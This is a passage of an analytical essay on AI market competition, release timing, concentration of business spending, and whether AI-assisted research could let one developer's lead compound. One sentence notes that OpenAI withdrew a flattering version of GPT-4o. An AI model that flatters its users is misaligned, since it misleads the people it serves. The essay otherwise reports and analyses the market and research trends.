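Later versions of the same structures closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Improving a structure was also expensive, because scientists usually had to grow new crystals and repeat the experiment. Hill and Stein give the example of a researcher who could get a good structure in a year but publishes a blurry one after six months. A second researcher then needs a full year to produce the good one, so the two together spend 18 months on a year's work.

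Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts all repeated structures, most of which were no better than the originals. Counting only the improved versions, at $120,000 each, gives about $2.5 billion. That figure may still be too high, because it assumes that nobody would have repeated the work without a race.

Researchers have contrasted work on protein structures with a survey of birds' eggs that an ornithologist published in 1960. If he had stopped halfway to beat a rival, someone else could have added the remaining species without repeating any of his work. Programmers can often add a missing feature to a program in the same way. A mistake in the program's basic design can be harder to fix, like a blurry protein structure, because programmers may have to rewrite everything that depends on it.

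### When later repair works

A company can safely fix its software after release if the damage in the meantime is small, someone notices it, and it can be undone. A photo app that crashes when it opens a large picture meets these conditions. Users see the crash and complain, the company issues a patch, and nobody has lost more than a few minutes.

Severe damage changes the result of the bug calculation above. Suppose six months of testing would have found a flaw with a 1% chance of destroying a customer's records, worth $5,000, before the patch arrives. This adds an expected loss of $50 per customer to an early release. Releasing now and patching later is then worth $70 to each customer, while testing first is worth $90. A larger market no longer favours releasing early, because each extra customer adds another chance of a loss that the patch cannot repair.

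The company may release early anyway. If customers do not know about the flaw, they will still pay $120, and the company will bear none of the loss unless they sue or leave. It has even less reason to wait if the flaw harms people who never bought the program, such as patients whose hospital cancels appointments after an attack. Competition alone will not make the company take these losses into account, but liability or regulation could.

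Fixing software after release also fails when the damage stays hidden until it can't be undone. A program that silently makes faulty backups may seem to work for years, until someone tries to restore one. A thief who copies a customer database leaves the original in place, so the company may learn about the theft only when the records appear for sale. A patch can then prevent another theft, but it cannot make the stolen records private again.

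Software that runs on its maker's computers is easier to repair than software on customers' machines, because the company can update it for everyone at once. *Patching the Cloud* points out that the company also bears more of the cost of defects. Most AI assistants run on their developers' computers, which is why OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Even withdrawing a hosted model cannot undo a crime that someone has already used it to commit.

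## Who leads in frontier AI, and for how long

If one company were taking over the AI market, its share would rise year after year, and it would keep its lead even when rivals released good products. It would also earn high margins, and newcomers would fail or stop trying. This happened in web search, where Google has handled about nine in ten searches for well over a decade, and Microsoft has gained only a small share despite years of heavy spending on Bing.

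Who leads in AI depends on the measure. Test scores show whose models are most capable, and user counts show which assistant is most popular. Companies' spending is a better guide to who might profit. Metered usage, counted in tokens, shows how much work programs send to each model, regardless of price. In 2025, ChatGPT had the most users, Anthropic received the largest share of companies' spending in a survey by one of its investors, and Google and xAI each led in tokens for part of the year on a popular marketplace.

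### Test scores

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026, according to Epoch AI. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures count models, but a company keeps the lead when its new model overtakes its old one. Epoch AI's scores and release dates show which company was ahead between August 2025 and mid-June 2026.

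| Leading model | Company | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 61 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 7, 2025 | 42 | 150.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 56 | 154.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 28 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 49 | 157.9 |
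| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | at least 54 | 161.3 |

Seven models led in those ten months, but six of them were OpenAI's. A customer who stayed with OpenAI throughout would have had access to the top-scoring model on 93% of days.

The leads were often tiny, though. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was also 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, although each score was uncertain by several points. Epoch AI had at first put Fable 5 one point ahead, according to ProPakistani, so a small revision changed which company led. Epoch AI counts a change of leader however small the difference in scores, and acknowledges that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

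The lead changed hands again in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, which scored 174, according to Epoch AI. Ten days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score, although it was three points behind on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Google had been about four months behind OpenAI in June, when its best model in Epoch AI's data scored 155, about what OpenAI had reached in February. It had caught up by late October, when Gemini 4 Carbon topped a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #192*, although customers could not yet use the model.

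Users do not always choose the higher-scoring model. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead is uncertain. In *AI #197*, published in early December, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but said he still mostly used Opus 5.5 because the new model had become less useful in many ways.

Few companies take part in this contest. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that every model that led the index from 2023 onwards came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

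### Consumers

ChatGPT leads among consumers, though nobody outside the companies audits the user counts. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, and Google told investors that its Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. The gap is wider than it looks, because someone who opens Gemini once in February counts towards the monthly figure but towards only one of four weekly figures. If the average monthly user opened the app in two weeks out of four, Gemini would have about 375 million weekly users, fewer than half as many as ChatGPT.

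ChatGPT's lead was not clearly growing, however. From October 2025 to February 2026, its reported weekly users rose about 13% from 800 million, while Gemini's reported monthly users rose about 15% from 650 million.

Other products are harder to rank. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant in May 2025, but it had built the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Someone who tries it once in a group chat counts as much as someone who uses it every day. Claude has far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT, even in the survey of technology workers that Awan and colleagues cite.

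ChatGPT has been the most popular assistant since its launch in November 2022, and it remained so when models from Anthropic and Google overtook OpenAI's on tests. Habit probably explains part of this. In *One LLM to rule them all?*, a podcast recorded in May 2025, Benzell and Fradkin discuss how strongly defaults affect consumers, and Fradkin says he does not expect consumers as a group to switch very actively. Defaults could also work against OpenAI, since Google has built Gemini into Android and Chrome.

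### What companies spend

Companies' spending has moved much faster. OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). These figures come from surveys by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor that benefits if other companies see Anthropic as the leader.

Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so four firms score 5,200 if one has 70% of the market and the others have 10% each. American competition authorities' 2023 guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

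| Share of business spending on language models | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 12% |
| HHI | 2,693 to 3,654 | 2,770 to 2,914 |

The lower figure for each year applies if the other firms are all tiny, and the higher one if they are a single firm. For 2025 the three named firms contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, and the others add at most 12² = 144. The market was therefore about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal firms.

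The HHI was in a similar range in both years, even though the largest firm had changed, because it measures how unequal the shares are, not who holds them. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 69% to 88%. Smaller suppliers were losing share to these three as a group, though no single firm was taking over. The figures may exaggerate their loss, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays nothing to the developer.

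Another source could give different shares. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) warns that Menlo's numbers measure usage while those of Ramp, a corporate card company, measure paid subscriptions, and that the two cover different groups of businesses. Averaging them would produce a number with no clear meaning.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of teams changed model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Market shares can still change quickly if the market is growing. Demirer and colleagues cite a Menlo estimate that businesses' spending on metered access rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion a year in the first half of 2025. A developer whose share fell from 50% to 27% over that period would still have increased its annual sales from $1.75 billion to $2.27 billion.

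Microsoft's experience suggests that access to customers does not guarantee sales. *The Inference Bottleneck* reports that in January 2026 Microsoft had 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats and 15 million paid Copilot seats, about one for every 30. Microsoft's share of people with a paid AI product had fallen from 18.8% to 11.5%. In March it added Claude to Copilot, so Anthropic now reaches some customers through a competitor.

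### Revenue and margins

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, provided better financial figures in October 2026. The company's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Auditors have to check the annual figures in such a filing, but they usually don't have to check the half-year ones.

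More recent comparisons of Anthropic with OpenAI rely on run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. If both reports are right, the companies have similar revenue, but neither figure is audited and the dates differ by two months.

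Run rates can also mislead when sales are changing fast. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year, while a run rate of $65 billion implies $5.4 billion a month. Mowshowitz notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, then picked up after it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. That timing fits the view that each new model brings in sales, though one episode is weak evidence.

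Anthropic's margins do not yet resemble a monopolist's. Its operating loss was $693 million, or 4% of revenue, compared with 184% a year earlier. On its own adjusted measure, it made an operating profit of 10% of revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but that figure is a poor guide to the business because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and those notes rose in value with the company.

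Anthropic's margins could rise further as it grows. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue rose by $15.1 billion between the two periods and computing costs by $6.6 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with 44 cents of extra computing costs. This is to be expected if training is a large part of the cost. These figures do not show that Anthropic could keep the difference if a rival cut prices.

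Anthropic's customers seem free to leave but have mostly been buying more. The prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so for every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who left, now spends about $900. Yet five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Anthropic has much less freedom to cut its own costs. It can cancel some of its contracts for computing and other infrastructure, which could total $807 billion, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. With such commitments, Anthropic could get into trouble if a few large customers moved to a better model, even if no company was about to monopolise the market.

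Prices are also a clue to how much power developers have. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet at the end of 2025 closed models handled about three-quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Customers may care about qualities that tests don't measure, or trust the developers of closed models more.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, finds that a model priced 10% lower gets only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concludes that closed developers keep pricing power for important work. But this compares different models, and cheaper ones tend to be weaker, so it doesn't show how many customers a developer would lose by raising the price of one model. Among companies that run the same open-weight model, those that charge 10% less get about 11% more use.

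### Who can still enter

Investors have kept funding newcomers. In 2025 they reportedly valued xAI and start-ups founded by two former OpenAI executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, at tens of billions of dollars each, according to Asoni and colleagues. British competition officials counted more than 120 new models in the seven months to April 2024.

Heavy spending has not guaranteed AI companies a secure place at the frontier. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, xAI's best recent model scored 149, about 12 points below OpenAI's. Meta did better with Muse Spark, which scored 155 in April 2026, close to Google's best model at the time. Meta could fund a second attempt from its advertising profits, but few start-ups could afford one. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so a new rival at the frontier would need investors willing to wait a long time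 for a return.

The number of suppliers looks more encouraging. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the number of developers whose models had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. However, 75 of the 85 published their models' weights, and the number with closed models had stayed at ten since April. The count also includes every developer that had ever offered a model there, so it cannot fall when one stops.

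Entry was even faster among companies that run models for others. Their number grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the newcomers ran open-weight models. Fourteen open-weight models were each available from at least ten companies. This competition makes it hard to charge much for running an open model, but it doesn't add competitors in training the best models.

### What programs actually use

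Demirer and colleagues combined data on metered usage from two sources, OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models through a single connection, and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Azure provided confidential records of how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Fradkin also works for Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

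On OpenRouter, the lead moved between companies during 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google then took the lead with its Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models and passed 40% by midyear. In late August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, and took a large share from both. The ten most-used models in December accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. The leading company generally held between 25% and 50% of usage.

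Users can switch models while staying loyal to the same company. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Anthropic had mainly moved its own customers to a better product. By contrast, when Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, came out, total usage grew without a visible loss for other popular models.

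These comparisons cover only 20 days before and after each release, so they miss customers who take months to move. They also cannot show what would have happened without the release. Anthropic might have lost many of those customers later if it had kept selling Claude 3.5, so it could have had good reason to hurry even though it took few customers from rivals.

The leading company varied by task. Google's models led in just over half of the categories Demirer and colleagues examined, while programmers preferred Anthropic's until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. The HHI was nearly 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. It was much lower for OpenRouter as a whole, so a company could dominate one kind of work without coming close to dominating the market.

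Most usage did not need the best model. In December 2025 about nine-tenths of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less on Artificial Analysis's index, when the best scored above 0.7. But token counts are a poor measure of revenue. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent to a model for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. A developer with the best model could therefore handle a small share of tokens and still earn a large share of revenue.

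### Why using two models may mean little

Many businesses use several AI models, and people who doubt that AI will become a monopoly often cite this. In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. This seems less important, however, given how little most of these firms use their other models. In June 2025, most of them sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model, so fewer than a quarter of all firms sent even a tenth of their tokens to models other than their main one.

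Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms that use several models are experimenting. For example, an insurer might send 95 of every 100 requests to one model and five to another that its engineers are trying out. A survey would count the insurer as a user of two models, but a rival that wants most of its business would still have to persuade it to move the 95 requests.

The Azure data count the models a firm uses, not its suppliers. A firm that uses a large OpenAI model to check contracts and a small one to sort email counts as using several models, even though it depends entirely on OpenAI. This would be common on Azure, where OpenAI's were the only widely used models during the study. A firm could also use OpenAI's models through Azure and buy Claude from Amazon, which Microsoft's records would not show. The share of firms with two suppliers could therefore be lower or higher than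 50%.

A second model can weaken the main supplier's position even if the insurer rarely uses it. The insurer has already paid to set it up, so it could switch quickly if that supplier doubled prices or fell a year behind.

OpenRouter has the opposite problem, because it attracts people who like to switch. Its customers are mostly young companies and app developers, and nearly half of its recent tokens were for programming. A business that is happy with one developer has little need for a marketplace, because it can buy directly. Suppose 90 of 100 firms buy directly and never switch, while the other ten use the marketplace and all change models in the same month. The marketplace's records would show a complete change of leader, even though only a tenth of the firms had switched.

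Some of the swings could also come from a few large apps, or from free trials that developers offer on OpenRouter before a release. Fradkin argues in the podcast that the data represent programmers fairly well, because the coding tools that use OpenRouter resemble more popular ones such as Cursor. He does not claim that the data represent consumers well.

The later version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the findings on turnover and on differences between models but leaves out the one on firms that use several models.

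### Few companies, no settled leader

The evidence fits an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, in which the lead is still contested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each led on some measure since the start of 2025, and together they receive most of what businesses spend on models. The consumer market is closer to winner-take-most, because ChatGPT has led for four years and its only rival of similar size is Google, which already reached most of the world's internet users.

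A market can look like this before it tips. In Arthur's model, one product always wins and the market tips after 25 customers on average, but the contest usually still looks close after the first dozen. Most of the figures on AI also come from years when many customers were buying for the first time. Once most businesses have chosen a supplier, developers will have to win sales from each other, and the leader may then be harder to displace than OpenAI was in 2023.

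The frequent changes of leader would also be a poor guide to the future if being ahead in AI began to help a company get further ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

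## Whether a lead in AI could compound

An AI company decides how fast to work based on the market it expects, which may differ from today's. Suppose a better model earns its developer an extra $5 billion before rivals catch up. If the developer's managers also see a 2% chance that the leader in 2028 will stay ahead for good, and value that position at $2 trillion, that chance adds $40 billion to the expected value of a lead. The frequent changes of leader since 2024 would not reassure them, because they are betting on the small chance that the changes will stop.

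The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others have warned that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state. They did so in a paper they signed in a personal capacity, which InfoCom describes in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). In his introduction to Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the blogger Noah Smith writes that many people in the industry believe AI will soon start improving itself very rapidly, and are racing to reach that point.

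### Revenue and computing power

A lead could grow through sales. A better model brings in more revenue, which the company spends on chips to train a still better model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop and consider it self-evident that individual AI companies already benefit from it.

A lead in AI compounds only if the feedback loop behind it has a strength above one. The strength is the product of the elasticities around the loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose two companies replace their chips every year and spend the same share of revenue on new ones, and one starts with 10% more computing power. If that brings in 5% more revenue, the loop has a strength of 0.5, and the advantage shrinks to 5% the next year and 2.5% the year after. If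 it brings in 12% more revenue, the strength is 1.2, and the advantage grows to about 25% after five years.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how strong this loop is for an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's faster, but that investors fund most of their spending. A company with few AI sales can therefore still buy chips if investors believe in it or if, like Meta, it has profits from another business. But investors may prefer to back whichever company is ahead, which would make the loop stronger. The loop is also slow, because a new data centre takes a long time to build.

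### Models that speed up research

A better model can also help its developer build the next one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains that much AI research consists of adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware. If a model can do some of this work, the staff can try more ideas. Some of those ideas improve the next model, which can then take over more of the work.

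An AI company can run many copies of a model at once. Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research told the publication Transformer that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest advances today. A company whose models were as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. Using AI to build better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, although some writers use the term only once AI does all the work.

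Cunningham and colleagues ask when such progress would keep speeding up without more staff or chips. Even full automation might not be enough, because new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Their condition for continued acceleration is r × e × c > 1. In this formula, r is the percentage gain in the efficiency of training methods from 1% more research effort, c is the gain in capability from 1% more efficiency, and e is the gain in research effort from a more capable model.

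They estimate that research effort and efficiency have each tripled every year, so r is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes c about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, one point of progress leads to about 0.6 more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points, so AI would make progress much faster but the loop would not sustain itself.

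These numbers are very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% is rising. But the required 15% could be rising too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, r is below 1 and a model has to help research by more than 15% per point.

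The loop can also stall when AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI makes the first one ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. If AI instead made the first step a hundred times cheaper, the total would still be $50.5 million. Experiments may be such a bottleneck, since they need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

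Naam, a futurist who expects very rapid progress but no explosion, estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Both estimates date from September 2026, and the gap between them shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about e.

### Measurements from inside the companies

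According to InfoCom, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with people giving only general direction, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Neither report shows how much sooner the next model will arrive. If a project's steps must be done in sequence and AI makes 26% of the work instantaneous, the project goes only about a third faster.

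Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided and may never do so. Writing code is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

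In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR later judged that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration of progress, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR made that second judgement after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

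This is the best outside evidence so far, but it has several weaknesses. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers tasks with easily checked answers. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. People may also deserve more of the credit for some advances. According to the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic attributed its Mythos model's large jump in capability to human efforts, without giving details.

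A single doubling of the pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. By the reasoning above, a loop in which each point produces 0.6 of another would eventually make progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues. If the loop stays at that strength, the pace will level off, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep increasing it.

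Naam saw no sign in September that the pace of AI progress was rising. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets his argument beside one by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain has required more research spending. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise not changed, but he thinks METR's data on unreleased models rule this out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links an earlier acceleration to a different cause, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with hard-to-check answers.

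### A rival that is always four months behind

Suppose a rival's model is always as capable as the leader's was four months earlier. The gap in capability then depends on how fast both are improving. If capability doubles every D months, the leader's model is 2^(4/D) times as capable as the rival's. The last column measures capability by the longest task a model can complete reliably.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's | Longest task for the rival when the leader can do eight hours |
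|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.41 | 5.7 hours |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 hours |
| 2 months | 4 | 2 hours |

The rival is four months behind in every row, but its disadvantage is larger when progress is faster. The first two rows are realistic. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time has doubled about every 6.5 months over the long run, and every three to four months since 2024. At a steady pace the multiple stays the same. If the doubling time went from two months back to eight, the multiple would fall from 4 to 1.41, so a brief spurt of progress would enlarge the lead only briefly.

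A lead grows if only the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and then works at twice the old pace for a year, while the rival stays at the old pace. The leader makes 24 months' worth of progress and the rival makes 12, so the gap grows from four months to 16.

A lead in AI is more likely to compound if the leader keeps its best models to itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anthropic's staff could use these models for research before any rival could buy access to them or train on their answers. Postponing a release therefore doesn't necessarily slow a company's research, and it may help the company stay ahead. But rivals have internal models too, and outsiders cannot easily tell whose are better.

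### From a technical lead to market power

A fourfold lead in capability would bring little market power if customers didn't need it. If most of the tasks in an insurance office take less than two hours, the rival in the bottom row can do them as well as the leader, and probably for less money. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as improving training methods, without becoming much more useful elsewhere. The leader's products would then be only slightly better than its rivals' despite its large lead in research.

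The leader would also need enough chips to serve the customers it attracted. And even at the fastest pace in the table, within four months the rival can do everything the leader can do today. To gain lasting power, the leader would have to use each four-month lead to win something that lasts longer, such as multi-year contracts, agents that customers build their work around, or a large share of next year's chips. A faster pace gives the leader more to offer in that time, because its models can do more kinds of work that the rival's can't. But customers also have to adopt new tools that quickly, and a bank that takes six months to test an agent will still be testing it when the rival releases a comparable one.

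### The dispute over a decisive lead

People who expect a decisive lead in AI often assume that it would end the competition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commentator Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that the winner takes all. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that quotes both, makes a similar assumption in its model, in which the first AI far beyond human ability can defeat any later one or keep rivals from building one. If so, a one-week lead would be as decisive as a one-year lead.

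Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line, because a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its competitor, for example by conquering it. Otherwise the competitor keeps learning. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Rivals can also copy more directly. According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

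Arbel and Tokson note that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI methods spread more easily, through research papers, access to models and staff who change jobs. Arbel and Tokson concede that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead if the returns to self-improvement were exponential, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. A rival would soon catch up once its own systems also began to improve themselves.

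Steady exponential growth would not widen the lead, since it leaves the multiple in the table unchanged. The growth rate would have to keep rising, as it would in a self-sustaining loop. On present evidence, Arbel and Tokson are right that this has not been shown. Their example of R1 is less reassuring than it seems, though. DeepSeek could respond within four months because OpenAI had released o1. If OpenAI had used the model only for its own research, rivals could not have studied its answers and would have lacked clear proof that the approach worked. A four-month delay would also matter more if capability doubled every two months.

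Anthropic seems to believe that its methods would help others. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company removed details from METR's report partly because they risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Arbel and Tokson could take this as support, since the knowledge would evidently be useful to anyone who got hold of it. But it also shows that a company can keep at least some of that knowledge secret for a time.

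### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test is how many months rivals take to match each new level of capability. If a lead is compounding, that delay should lengthen, or at least stay the same while the pace of progress keeps rising. If knowledge spreads as Arbel and Tokson expect, the delay should stay short or shrink. Epoch AI's measurements show the lag of open-weight models growing from three months to four, which is too small a change to support either view. The measurements also don't cover the gap between internal models.

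It would also help to know whether other companies have sped up, since METR studied only Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google have also doubled their pace, AI is speeding up research across the industry and Anthropic has gained no lead from it. If only Anthropic has doubled its pace, its rivals should be falling behind by several months a year, and the gap should eventually appear in their released models.

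To find out whether the loop can sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their training methods are improving, how they divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing, then compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, adding millions of AI researchers might not help much either.

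Outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting. Hinton, Pachocki and the others who signed the paper on automated research want governments to place auditors inside the companies and to require the companies to report the share of research that AI does and the pace of progress.

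A company's behaviour may also show whether it expects its lead to compound. A company that expects this would have reason to delay releasing its newest models and use them for its own research, even if it lost some sales. The time between the end of a model's training and its release should then grow. Longer safety tests would also delay releases, so an auditor would need to check what the company's researchers were doing with the model before its release.

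## How the size of the prize sets the speed of a race

Economists Glenn Loury, in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in 1980, modelled races between firms to make the same discovery, decades before AI companies began to compete. In these early models, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses once how much to invest, and the firms' choices determine how fast the research goes. The first firm to succeed gets a patent, and the others get nothing.

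Suppose two drug companies are competing for a patent worth $100 million, and each company's chance of winning it equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend $10 million, each has a 50% chance. If one raises its spending to $15 million, its chance rises to 60%, so it gains $10 million in expectation for an extra $5 million. Its rival's expected winnings fall by the same $10 million. Economists call this effect business stealing, and each company ignores the loss because it falls on its rival. Together they have spent an extra $5 million on a patent that one of them would have won anyway, though patients may get the drug a little sooner. The companies stop raising their spending at $25 million each, because another dollar would then bring in less than a dollar of expected gain.

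The companies would spend more on a more valuable patent. If it were worth $200 million, each would spend $50 million. But their spending depends on how much more the winner earns than the loser, not just on the patent's value. If the loser of the $100 million race could still earn $60 million from a similar drug, the companies would be competing for only $40 million and would spend $10 million each.

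A drug company that hurries may waste money, but its mistakes don't usually ruin its rivals. In models of AI races, a mistake by one developer can harm all of them.

### Cutting safety to win

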